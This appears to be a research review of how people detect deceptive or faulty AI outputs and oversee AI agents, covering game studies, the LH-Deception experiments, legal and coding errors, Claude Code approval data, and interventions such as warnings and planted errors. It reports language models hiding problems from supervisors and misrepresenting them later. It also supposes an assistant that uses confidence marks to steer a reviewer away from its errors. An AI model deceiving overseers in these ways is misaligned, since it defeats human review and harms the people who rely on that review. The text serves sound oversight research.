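Most of these detectors are models, so the results are weak evidence about human suspicion. The best human benchmark comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent European powers, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Everyone makes alliances, and most alliances end in betrayal, but no player is secretly assigned the role of liar.

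In 2020, Peskov and colleagues released messages from 12 games between people. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and receivers marked whether they thought it was. The two sets of labels let researchers count the lies that receivers caught, the lies they believed and the true messages they doubted. Lies were fairly rare, with 80 in a sample of 1,000 messages used in *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a study of automatic lie detection. Lies about a player's moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages.

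In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) used similar labels in 24 games that mixed people with Cicero, an AI system from Meta. The human players marked the messages they thought were lies. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. But people broke more of their commitments than Cicero did, and the players correctly identified only five human lies.

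The human players were therefore more suspicious of Cicero, even though it broke its word less. They could usually tell which players were Cicero, and may have distrusted it because its messages seemed odd or because it was an AI. To count broken commitments, Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to extract promises from messages and compared them with the players' moves. This avoids relying on a player's own account of its honesty, but it counts an honest change of plan as a broken commitment, and the software sometimes misread messages.

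Other experiments have put people in groups with AI agents but asked them to identify the AI. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people identified the AI more accurately than AI examiners, which were right only 47% of the time. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a game with hidden AI players. Language models that read the transcripts identified the AI players better than chance but clearly worse than the pupils did. The results with Cicero suggest that recognising an AI is a different skill from recognising deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents playing a text version of Among Us, lists mixed groups of people and AI as future work.

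### A supervisor's trust over a long project

At work, unlike in these games, a supervisor usually judges the same agent over many connected tasks. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with language models in both roles. One model completed 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up company, from estimating the size of a market to writing a launch plan. A second model supervised it, gave feedback and could ask for up to three attempts at each task. Unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw unless they got a report in two weeks, put pressure on the first model.

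After each attempt, the supervisor updated its trust on a scale from −1 to 1, starting at 0. When the project was over, a third model, the auditor, used the whole history to check each step for deception.

The auditor found deception in 21% of the interactions with Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate among 11 models, and in 79% of those with an early version of DeepSeek V3, the highest. Supervisors had less trust in the models with higher deception rates. Their average trust in that version of DeepSeek V3 was below −0.75.

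Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust, but the supervisor may have been reacting to poor work. Its satisfaction with the work fell along with its trust, and a model that struggles with a task has more to cover up. The researchers also averaged trust over all 14 tasks, which doesn't show whether it fell after the deception occurred. To show that the supervisor could detect deception, they would have to compare its trust after honest and deceptive work of the same quality.

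In a separate comparison, an auditor that could see the history found 7.1% more deception than one that saw only the step after each event. Some models left out a problem at first and misrepresented it several steps later. A human supervisor would also have trouble detecting this, especially if she remembered only the gist of earlier reports. The simulated supervisor had a similar limit because it kept recent exchanges word for word but only summaries of older ones.

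### When nobody expects a liar

Werewolf players know from the rules that someone is lying, so in truth-default terms they begin the game suspicious. They also have little to do but look for the liar, and in Kao and colleagues' version they learn a player's role after eliminating them. The insurance reviewer, by contrast, has summaries to finish, is not told that anything is wrong, and gets little feedback.

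The same evidence should also raise a reviewer's suspicion less than a game player's. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one of her four agents is deceptive, so she starts with a 0.5% suspicion of each. Evidence that doubles the odds against one agent should raise her suspicion of it to about 1%. In a game where one of four players is certain to be a deceiver, the same evidence would raise suspicion from 25% to 40%. A player who accuses someone at 40% may be playing well, but a reviewer who reported an agent at 1% would nearly always be wrong.

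Scores that work in a game can fail when deceivers are rare. If one of four agents is deceptive in 2% of cases, a reviewer who never suspects any of them has a Brier score of 0 when all are honest and 1 when one is deceptive, for an average of 0.02. A reviewer who gives every agent a 5% chance of being deceptive averages about 0.03, which is worse. As with overall accuracy, the reviewer who never looks for the problem gets the better score. Researchers would need to report separately how reviewers do in the few cases with a deceptive agent.

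In other ways, games may make detection look harder than it is at work. A villager usually can't check an alibi, but the reviewer can open the claim file. Werewolves also have instructions to hide, while many misleading outputs are accidental and contain contradictions that nobody has tried to cover up.

Werewolf and Mafia are better for comparing how observers weigh accusations than for estimating how many deceptive outputs people would catch at work. Diplomacy is closer to work in some respects, because most messages are honest and relationships last, but its players still expect betrayal. A more realistic test would give people a long project with several agents, include no deceptive agent in most runs, and not ask about deception until the end.

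## How do people check AI work outside the laboratory?

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves which AI outputs to check. They say they check more when a mistake would matter, and less when they are busy or the system has been doing well. Usage logs show how often people approve or question an AI system's work, but not whether there was an error to catch. The clearest evidence of missed errors comes from court filings and studies in which programmers did realistic tasks.

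### Choosing when to check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight students and four working professionals who regularly used generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully.

How much people checked the AI's work depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One person would not use the AI's output directly for a high-priority task. Another checked less when rushing, even if the work suffered. A third checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job, an example of automation complacency.

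People could also interact with an AI system at length without evaluating its work. One person described long exchanges in which they mostly sent replies such as "this did not work, fix this". Another rarely looked at what a coding agent was doing unless the result failed.

Some interviewees skipped checks deliberately, but others realised only afterwards that they had skipped them. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews probably understate unintentional lapses, because people can't report the ones they never noticed.

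Checking mainly when the stakes are high makes sense, for the same reason the insurance reviewer should keep checking large claims. But people also need to know how likely an error is, and these users often judged the likelihood by whether the result seemed to work.

Following people over time could show whether they check less as they get used to AI. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times in about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematics problems, 48% of answers were correct, but about 83% of people believed their answer was correct. People were also less confident that they could prove their answers than that the answers were right.

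This is weak evidence of change. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people dropped out while others joined, so the later groups may have contained keener users. The survey asked people whether an answer was correct only when they had used ChatGPT on that problem, so the figures behind the 35-point gap may come from different people. The accuracy figures for the four problems also seem to come from groups of different sizes, since 95.2% fits 20 people out of 21 and 47.8% fits 11 out of 23. Hümmer and colleagues call the study a pilot and ran no statistical tests.

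### Work that looks finished

Conversation logs cover far more people. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude models to search 9,830 conversations from one week in January for 11 kinds of behaviour, such as checking facts or stating a goal.

In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. People gave more direction in these conversations than in the others. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

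Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It also offers less worrying explanations: factual accuracy matters less for the design of a web page than for a legal analysis, and people may test a program or show a draft to a colleague after the conversation ends. A log of the conversation would not show either check. The insurance reviewer would also look careless in such a log, even if she compared every summary with a paper file on her desk.

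### Invented court cases

Language models sometimes invent legal precedents, and lawyers have filed them without looking them up. Some of these failures come to light because court filings are public and opponents and judges have reasons to read them closely. By around the middle of 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,400 cases from the previous three years in which courts had dealt with AI errors, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. The number of new decisions had seemed to be growing exponentially in late 2025 but then levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter, or roughly four a day.

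In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited numerous cases that did not exist. After learning that one filing contained an invented precedent, he promised not to do it again, but he cited more invented cases in the next sentence, even though he had feedback, professional training and a good deal to lose.

Citations of nonexistent cases are unusually easy to catch, because a lawyer can search for the case. Seeing that a real case does not support the argument takes legal judgement, and filings probably also contain errors of this harder kind that nobody has noticed.

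The database can't show how often lawyers fail to check. It includes people who represented themselves, and it leaves out both the invented citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that the courts missed. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The plateau could mean that lawyers have become more careful, that models invent fewer cases, or that judges have stopped writing about every invented case.

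### Checks that miss the flaw

The lawyers could have caught their errors with a simple search. Programmers often check AI-written code, but they don't always test for the right problem.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two tasks that used ready-made security functions. The first was to connect a program securely to a server, and the second was to let a program read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then ran on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told all the developers that their code would be assessed for security.

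| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working code, server task | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Working code, Gmail task | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time, server task | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average time, Gmail task | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs | 0 | 0 |
| Developers who said their program was not secure | 8 of 44 | 3 of 44 |

Copilot helped people write working code faster but did not make the code significantly more secure. On the server task, none of the programs checked that the security certificate belonged to the server they meant to contact, so they could accept a genuine certificate issued to a different server.

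Nobody wrote a fully secure program without AI either, so misplaced trust in Copilot can't be the main explanation. Many developers probably didn't know what to look for. The difference in how many recognised that their code was insecure (eight versus three) was not statistically significant. "Fully secure" was also a strict standard, since one flaw was enough to fail.

Only two developers deliberately brought up security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified security protocol, and 42% of the missing certificate checks on the server task. But it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the flaws in the Gmail programs. So a developer who asked for a review could have removed some flaws and still wrongly believed the program was safe.

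When the task doesn't mention security, people may not think of it at all. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini. Only two caught security flaws that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the AI's program took a user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. Few or none of the engineers asked for secure code in their first prompt. (The paper says in one place that none did and in another that 12 of the 14 didn't.)

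Bappy and colleagues argue that AI leads engineers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it, and that they may be short of time by then. The interviews support this, but the researchers did not watch anyone work without AI, so they can't show that the same engineers would have thought about security earlier without it. One engineer also said the output was good enough for a study but wouldn't be for his actual job.

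Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory study that shows where checks fail. In the study, 36 people each wrote six short Python programs with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden flaw but passed the automatic tests. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. The table shows what happened to the 71 flawed programs with usable results.

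| What the participant did | Programs |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the flaw | 26 |

Participants fixed two more flaws in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and a test without a refund could not reveal the error. In five cases, people produced the evidence they needed but misread it.

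Participants were confident (4 or 5 out of 5) in 79% of the programs whose flaws they failed to fix. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although finding a flaw also makes a task take longer. Better programmers caught more flaws, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

Participants fixed 28% of flaws in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. They checked about as often in both rounds but recognised more of the flaws in the second. A visible flaw also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came immediately after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall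 fix rate of 39% is weak evidence about flaws in general.

### From judging answers to approving actions

An AI agent can take actions in addition to writing text. If the insurer lets its assistant change policy records, send letters and pay claims, but asks the reviewer to approve each action first, her work changes in three ways.

The overseer of an AI agent gets more requests, because one insurance claim may require dozens of actions. She also has more to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the plans, reasoning, tool choices and messages between components that an overseer may have to follow, often faster than she can read them. She may also have to approve an action long before its effects appear. If the agent wrongly removes flood cover from a policy, the error may go unnoticed until the customer's house floods.

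How soon people notice an error depends on the field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that faulty software often fails a test or crashes, while a mistake in legal work may stay hidden until a qualified person examines it. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software, which may be one of the easier fields to check.

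Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. It also reports that by June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

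An approval rate doesn't show how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are bad, and the user rejects 30. If she rejects exactly the bad ones, she catches every error. If she rejects 30 at random, she would catch about one on average. Her approval rate is 97% in both cases. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if only one request in 1,000 were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

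Measuring how often people catch bad requests requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

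If the testers had rejected 3% of safe requests, the overall rate at which ordinary users reject requests, their sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5, meaning they were somewhat able to tell dangerous commands from safe ones but very reluctant to refuse. But this calculation combines data from two different groups, and Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate. Without that rate, the fall from 17% to 5% could be due to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity or lapses of attention, as in the older research on long watches.

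People probably do better when their own files are at risk than they did in this test. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to emphasise how poorly people had done. Still, the commands were meant to be obvious, and nearly seven in eight testers approved them.

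### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who approve fewer actions individually may still be supervising. Another Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

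One interpretation is that experienced users stop approving routine requests one by one and step in when something looks wrong. This fits Anthropic's finding that users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language before the agent starts, so users can judge it more easily than a command late in a long series.

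Selective supervision can also catch more errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and one of them is dangerous. A developer who has to approve all 100, and catches dangerous requests at the testers' rate, has about a 14% chance of stopping it. If she instead examines only the ten requests that delete files or send data elsewhere, she might have a 50% chance of catching a dangerous one among them. She would then do better overall as long as there is at least a 27% chance that the dangerous request is one of the ten.

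The logs don't show that experienced users supervise the agent well. These users may interrupt more often because they give it harder tasks or because they have changed their minds about what they want. People who found the agent unhelpful had probably given up long before their 750th session. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users don't intervene much more often, which is fair, since the difference is only four turns in 100. Anthropic acknowledges, in the text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they had never liked.

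Users also have to be watching an agent to know when to interrupt it. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A user who does that has given up permission requests without replacing them with another check.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with time. They argue that people need attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work to supervise an agent, and that relying on agents weakens all three. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." This extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to AI agents.

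Their paper reports no new experiment and argues its position from existing evidence. Decades of research on automation show that people monitor reliable systems poorly. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Users report that constant supervision is dull and tiring. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent.

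That evidence supports the claim that people often supervise agents badly. The claim that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it is an inference. To test it directly, researchers would have to measure the same people's ability to catch an agent's errors before and after months of supervision, and compare them with people who had done other work.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. In it, a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success and trains the system on it. The system then learns to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, so the next user looks even less closely. The first half of this loop resembles what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models for human approval. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that approvals of agents' actions have had this effect.

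People may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. One counterargument is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in a plan already under way. That makes adaptation harder but not impossible. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught nearly twice as many flaws in their second round, after seeing their results from the first.

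### Losing the skill to check

One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated everything. The best-known attempt to measure such a loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but only in some examinations.

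The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before doctors began using AI and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have found less. The patients may also have differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not capture.

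Another result suggests that something besides skill had changed. When doctors used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found without it earlier. If lost skill were the only change, the AI would have made up for only half of the loss, even though it was meant to help doctors find more adenomas. Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill, though their habits may change in that time.

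The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. The two are related, because a doctor has to find a growth unaided to notice that the AI has missed it. Likewise, the insurance reviewer must be able to read a policy herself to see what a summary has left out. Her employer could check whether she was losing that ability by having her summarise a few files without the assistant every month and comparing her results with those of a colleague who had never used it.

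## What helps people catch more misleading outputs?

An employer could help a reviewer catch a larger share of AI errors by warning her about them, making her think before she approves anything, planting errors in the outputs she reviews, scheduling breaks or training her. But the employer also has to check whether she has become better at telling bad outputs from good ones or just flags more of everything.

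If a warning raised the insurance reviewer's catch rate from 40%, as in her later week, to 60%, as in her first, and her false alarm rate also returned from 4% to 10%, her d′ would hardly change. If training instead raised her catch rate to 60% and left her false alarm rate at 4%, her d′ would rise from 1.50 to 2.00, meaning she had become better at telling misleading summaries from accurate ones.

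### Three experiments with warnings

Warnings are cheap, and many chatbots already display one. Experiments on whether they work have had mixed results.

Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both. Scientific American reports that students who received the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and students rarely checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit, set to imitate a real deadline, made them check less often. These results show how often students checked, but not how many errors they caught or how many correct answers they rejected.

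Before participants classified images with advice from a mock AI, Peters and Scharlau told one group to stay cautious, because some AI errors are obvious to people and intuition is a useful guide to the rest. They told a second group that the AI might make some errors but generally did well, and that they should use its advice.

The call for caution didn't help. Participants' ability to classify the images (d′) improved by 0.85 over working alone in the cautioned group and by 0.89 in the other. The cautioned group gained slightly less from correct advice. It also seemed to lose slightly less from incorrect advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran the experiment with two kinds of image, each in a laboratory and online, and only one of the four versions showed a benefit.

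Halfway through, the AI's accuracy fell in stages from 90% to 45% and then recovered. Participants did no better after the recovery than before the decline. Their trust ratings are hard to use as evidence either way because the paper reports them inconsistently. According to the abstract, trust rose after the decline, and the printed regression coefficients fit a rise, but the results section and the conclusion report a fall.

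Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success. Participants played clinicians who had to decide whether a tissue sample showed a disease, based on whether it contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all of which had the same 60-to-40 split of colours.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third, they gave some participants a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table compares these results with those of Peters and Scharlau. For Vicente and Matute, the figures for rejecting correct advice come from samples with the opposite 60-to-40 split, which were about as hard to judge. The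 values in the last column are rough because the calculation treats each group as a single reviewer telling wrong advice from right.

| Experiment | What participants heard about errors | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Scharlau | Some errors may occur | 54% | 14% | 1.2 |
| | Stay cautious | 56% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Vicente and Matute, first | Nothing | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
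| | 80% correct | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| | 20% wrong | 87% | 7% | 2.6 |
| Vicente and Matute, second | Nothing | 70% | 6% | 2.1 |
| | General warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |
| Vicente and Matute, third | Nothing | 65% | 3% | 2.3 |
| | General warning | 68% | 5% | 2.1 |

The second experiment is the best evidence that warnings help, because participants who were warned rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. But in the third experiment, the same warning on the same task made no significant difference while people were using the AI. In the two experiments combined, participants caught about 76% of wrong advice with the warning and 68% without it.

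Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right. Their first experiment only weakly supports this. The students who heard "20% wrong" caught the most errors, but not significantly more than those who heard "80% correct".

The third experiment also included people who classified the samples without AI. They correctly classified 96% of the samples that the AI mislabelled, while people who had both the AI and the warning correctly classified 68%. Withholding the AI's advice would have prevented far more of these errors than the warning did.

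Some participants also kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. In the third experiment, people misclassified the same kind of sample 24% of the time if they had used the AI without a warning, 15% if they had used it with one, and 6% if they had never used it. Because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the people who had never used the AI, Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning kept people from picking up the AI's bias. This argument is weak because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The second experiment supports the conclusion better, since the unwarned group had an error rate of about 28% and the warned group had one of 14%.

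### Why warnings work in some tasks and not others

A warning encourages people to rely on their own judgement, which helps only if their judgement is good. Peters and Scharlau's participants found the images hard. Their average d′ when working alone was 0.95, equivalent to about 68% correct answers for someone who favours neither category. When the AI's advice contradicted the answer a participant had given alone, the AI was wrong in only 34% of cases, so a participant who always kept her own answer in these cases would have been wrong about twice as often as she was right.

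In Vicente and Matute's task, the same policy of telling people to trust their own judgment would have worked well. People without AI made errors on only about 3% of the samples. If the AI's users could judge the samples equally well, the AI was wrong in about 86% of the cases where they would have disagreed with it.

The comparison groups differed too. Peters and Scharlau told all participants that the AI might make mistakes, so their experiment tested a stronger warning against a weaker one. Vicente and Matute's unwarned groups heard nothing about errors. A warning may matter most to people who haven't considered that the AI could be wrong, and few chatbot users can still be in that position.

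Neither explanation accounts for the difference between Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, which used the same warning and task. The effect of warnings may be small and variable. Timing could also matter, since most of these warnings appeared once, before the work began. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced reliance on wrong answers.

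The Boston experiment also measured a different outcome. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. A warning can affect one of these without affecting the others. A student may doubt an answer but have no time to check it, or check it and miss the mistake. The insurance reviewer can resolve her doubts by opening the claim file, so a warning could help if it makes her open more files. If she instead flags summaries that seem odd without opening the files, most of the extra summaries she sends back will be accurate.

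### Making people think first

People are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. An employer could therefore require reviewers to record their own answer first, which is an example of what researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Mitchell and colleagues list this and other kinds for AI agents, such as letting users choose whether to see the agent's recommendation, or prompting users at an important step to say what evidence would change their minds.

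Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that cognitive forcing can make people less likely to follow wrong AI recommendations. This doesn't prove that they have become better judges, because they may also reject more correct recommendations. But having to work out an answer from the claim file gives a reviewer evidence she would otherwise lack, which can raise her sensitivity. A ten-second wait before she can click "approve" helps only if she uses the time to look at the file.

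Cognitive forcing takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance. Earlier, the insurance reviewer's checks took two minutes and caught 60% of errors, and each error she missed cost the insurer 100 minutes. Suppose that she instead reads the file and writes down the main dates, sums and exclusions before she sees the summary. This takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors. The extra two minutes catch an extra 20% of errors, so they pay for themselves only if the error rate is above:

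2 ÷ (0.20 × 100) = 10%

For claims where an error would lose her 500 minutes, the threshold falls to 2%. She couldn't do this for all 200 summaries anyway, because at four minutes each they would take over 13 hours. The requirement makes most sense for large or complicated claims.

Requiring users to approve an AI tool's work doesn't guarantee that they think about it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that helps researchers find and summarise published studies on a question. The user has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. Another 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a 1 or 2.

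People who were more willing to trust unchecked output also expected the tool to save them more time. Since nobody had completed a full review, Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers partly reflect a general attitude to AI. The checkpoints don't seem to have made the tool unpleasant to use, since 27 participants rated its usability highly and some asked for more or clearer checkpoints. But the researchers only measured opinions. They didn't test how many errors people caught at the checkpoints or compare the tool with a version without checkpoints.

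An employer might also give the reviewer a second AI system to help her check. This can backfire if the second system also recommends a decision. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people missed errors when a language model gave them a recommended decision along with supporting information.

### When the assistant states its confidence

An assistant could also help by marking the summaries it is unsure about, so the reviewer knows where to look. How much this helps depends on how accurate the marks are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain errors and the assistant marks 100 as uncertain. The reviewer checks only those 100 and catches 60% of the errors in them.

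| | Informative marks | Meaningless marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 100 marked summaries | 30 | 5 |
| Errors in the 900 unmarked summaries | 20 | 45 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 3 |
| Time spent checking | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |

If the marks are informative, she catches 18 of the 30 errors she would find by checking everything, in a tenth of the time. If they are meaningless, she catches no more than she would by checking 100 summaries at random. She may do worse in practice, because she could feel reassured about the 900 unmarked summaries, which would contain nearly all of the errors.

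Dhuliawala and colleagues found that people can learn to use confidence scores when they get feedback, but that a few confident errors do lasting damage to their trust. Without feedback, the insurance reviewer would have to check some unmarked summaries too to discover that the marks were meaningless. In 100 unmarked summaries, she could expect about two errors if the marks were informative and five if they weren't, so she would need to check several hundred to be fairly sure which was true.

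A deceptive system could use the same marks to steer her away from its errors. If training had rewarded the assistant for errors that reviewers missed, it might mark harmless details as doubtful and leave the errors that favoured the insurer unmarked.

### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, and after the screener responds, a message reveals that the weapon was a test. Evans and colleagues did something similar with their test mammograms.

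Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the output of AI agents. A reviewer who misses one could get a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest canaries for the agent itself. For example, a company could deliberately delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent reports that it can't.

Planted errors could help the insurance reviewer by giving her ground-truth feedback. Without it, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments didn't learn to doubt a bad adviser. Planted errors would also make errors seem more common. If she reads 200 summaries a day and 1% contain errors, she sees two errors a day. If her employer adds eight summaries with planted errors, she sees ten in 208, or 4.8%.

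The higher rate would probably lower her criterion without changing her d′, as more common signals did in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment. Only the feedback could improve her ability to tell good summaries from bad, by showing her what an error looks like and which parts of the file to read.

Finally, planted errors let her employer measure how well she catches errors. Over 20 working days, the employer would learn whether she caught each of 160 planted errors. If she caught 60% of them, the standard error would be about four percentage points. She would see only about 40 real errors in that time, and nobody would have a list of them. The employer should also record how many sound summaries she flags.

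Catching a planted error saves no later work, so planting errors doesn't change whether the insurer gains from the checks. At a 1% error rate, the insurer would be encouraging checks that take more time than they save, unless it counts the harm to claimants or wants early warning of a fault. Before the summary affects a claim, the insurer also has to remove every planted error she misses.

A more basic problem is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Suppose the employer plants only wrong dates because they are easy to make, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong dates but only 20% of missing policy exclusions. If real errors are evenly divided between the two, her actual catch rate is 50%, but her employer believes it is 80%. Feedback could widen the gap by teaching her to look for wrong dates.

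The insurer could instead test reviewers with errors that the assistant has really made. But it can reuse only errors that somebody has noticed, so the test would leave out the kinds that reviewers always miss. To include some of those, the insurer would need experts to check a random sample of complete files slowly, without seeing the assistant's summaries.

### Signs that review is failing

Some warning signs are visible in ordinary review records, without planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complicated. Other warning signs are that a reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less, or stops asking for more information when the stakes are high. They also suggest monitoring whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer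 tires.

They haven't tested these proposals. Review time is a plausible sign, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the hidden flaw. But each sign has innocent explanations. If the reviewer's average time falls from two minutes to 40 seconds and she still approves 95% of summaries, she may have stopped opening files, or she may have learned exactly where in a file to look. Planted errors would help distinguish the two, because her catch rate would fall only in the first case.

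Measuring people this way can also change what they do. A reviewer who knows her employer tracks her time can leave each file open for two minutes while she reads something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that such records are a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use to judge her performance rather than support her.

### Breaks, rotation and workload

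Mackworth's watchers recovered after a rest or a telephone call, so breaks are worth trying. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks for people who oversee AI agents, shifts for long or risky jobs, and rotation between tasks. They don't report any experiment that tested these measures on people reviewing AI outputs.

Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command less often late in a session, so shorter sessions might help. But if the testers had learned to expect safe requests rather than grown tired, a break might not have changed that expectation. Breaks also wouldn't help the insurance reviewer open a file any faster.

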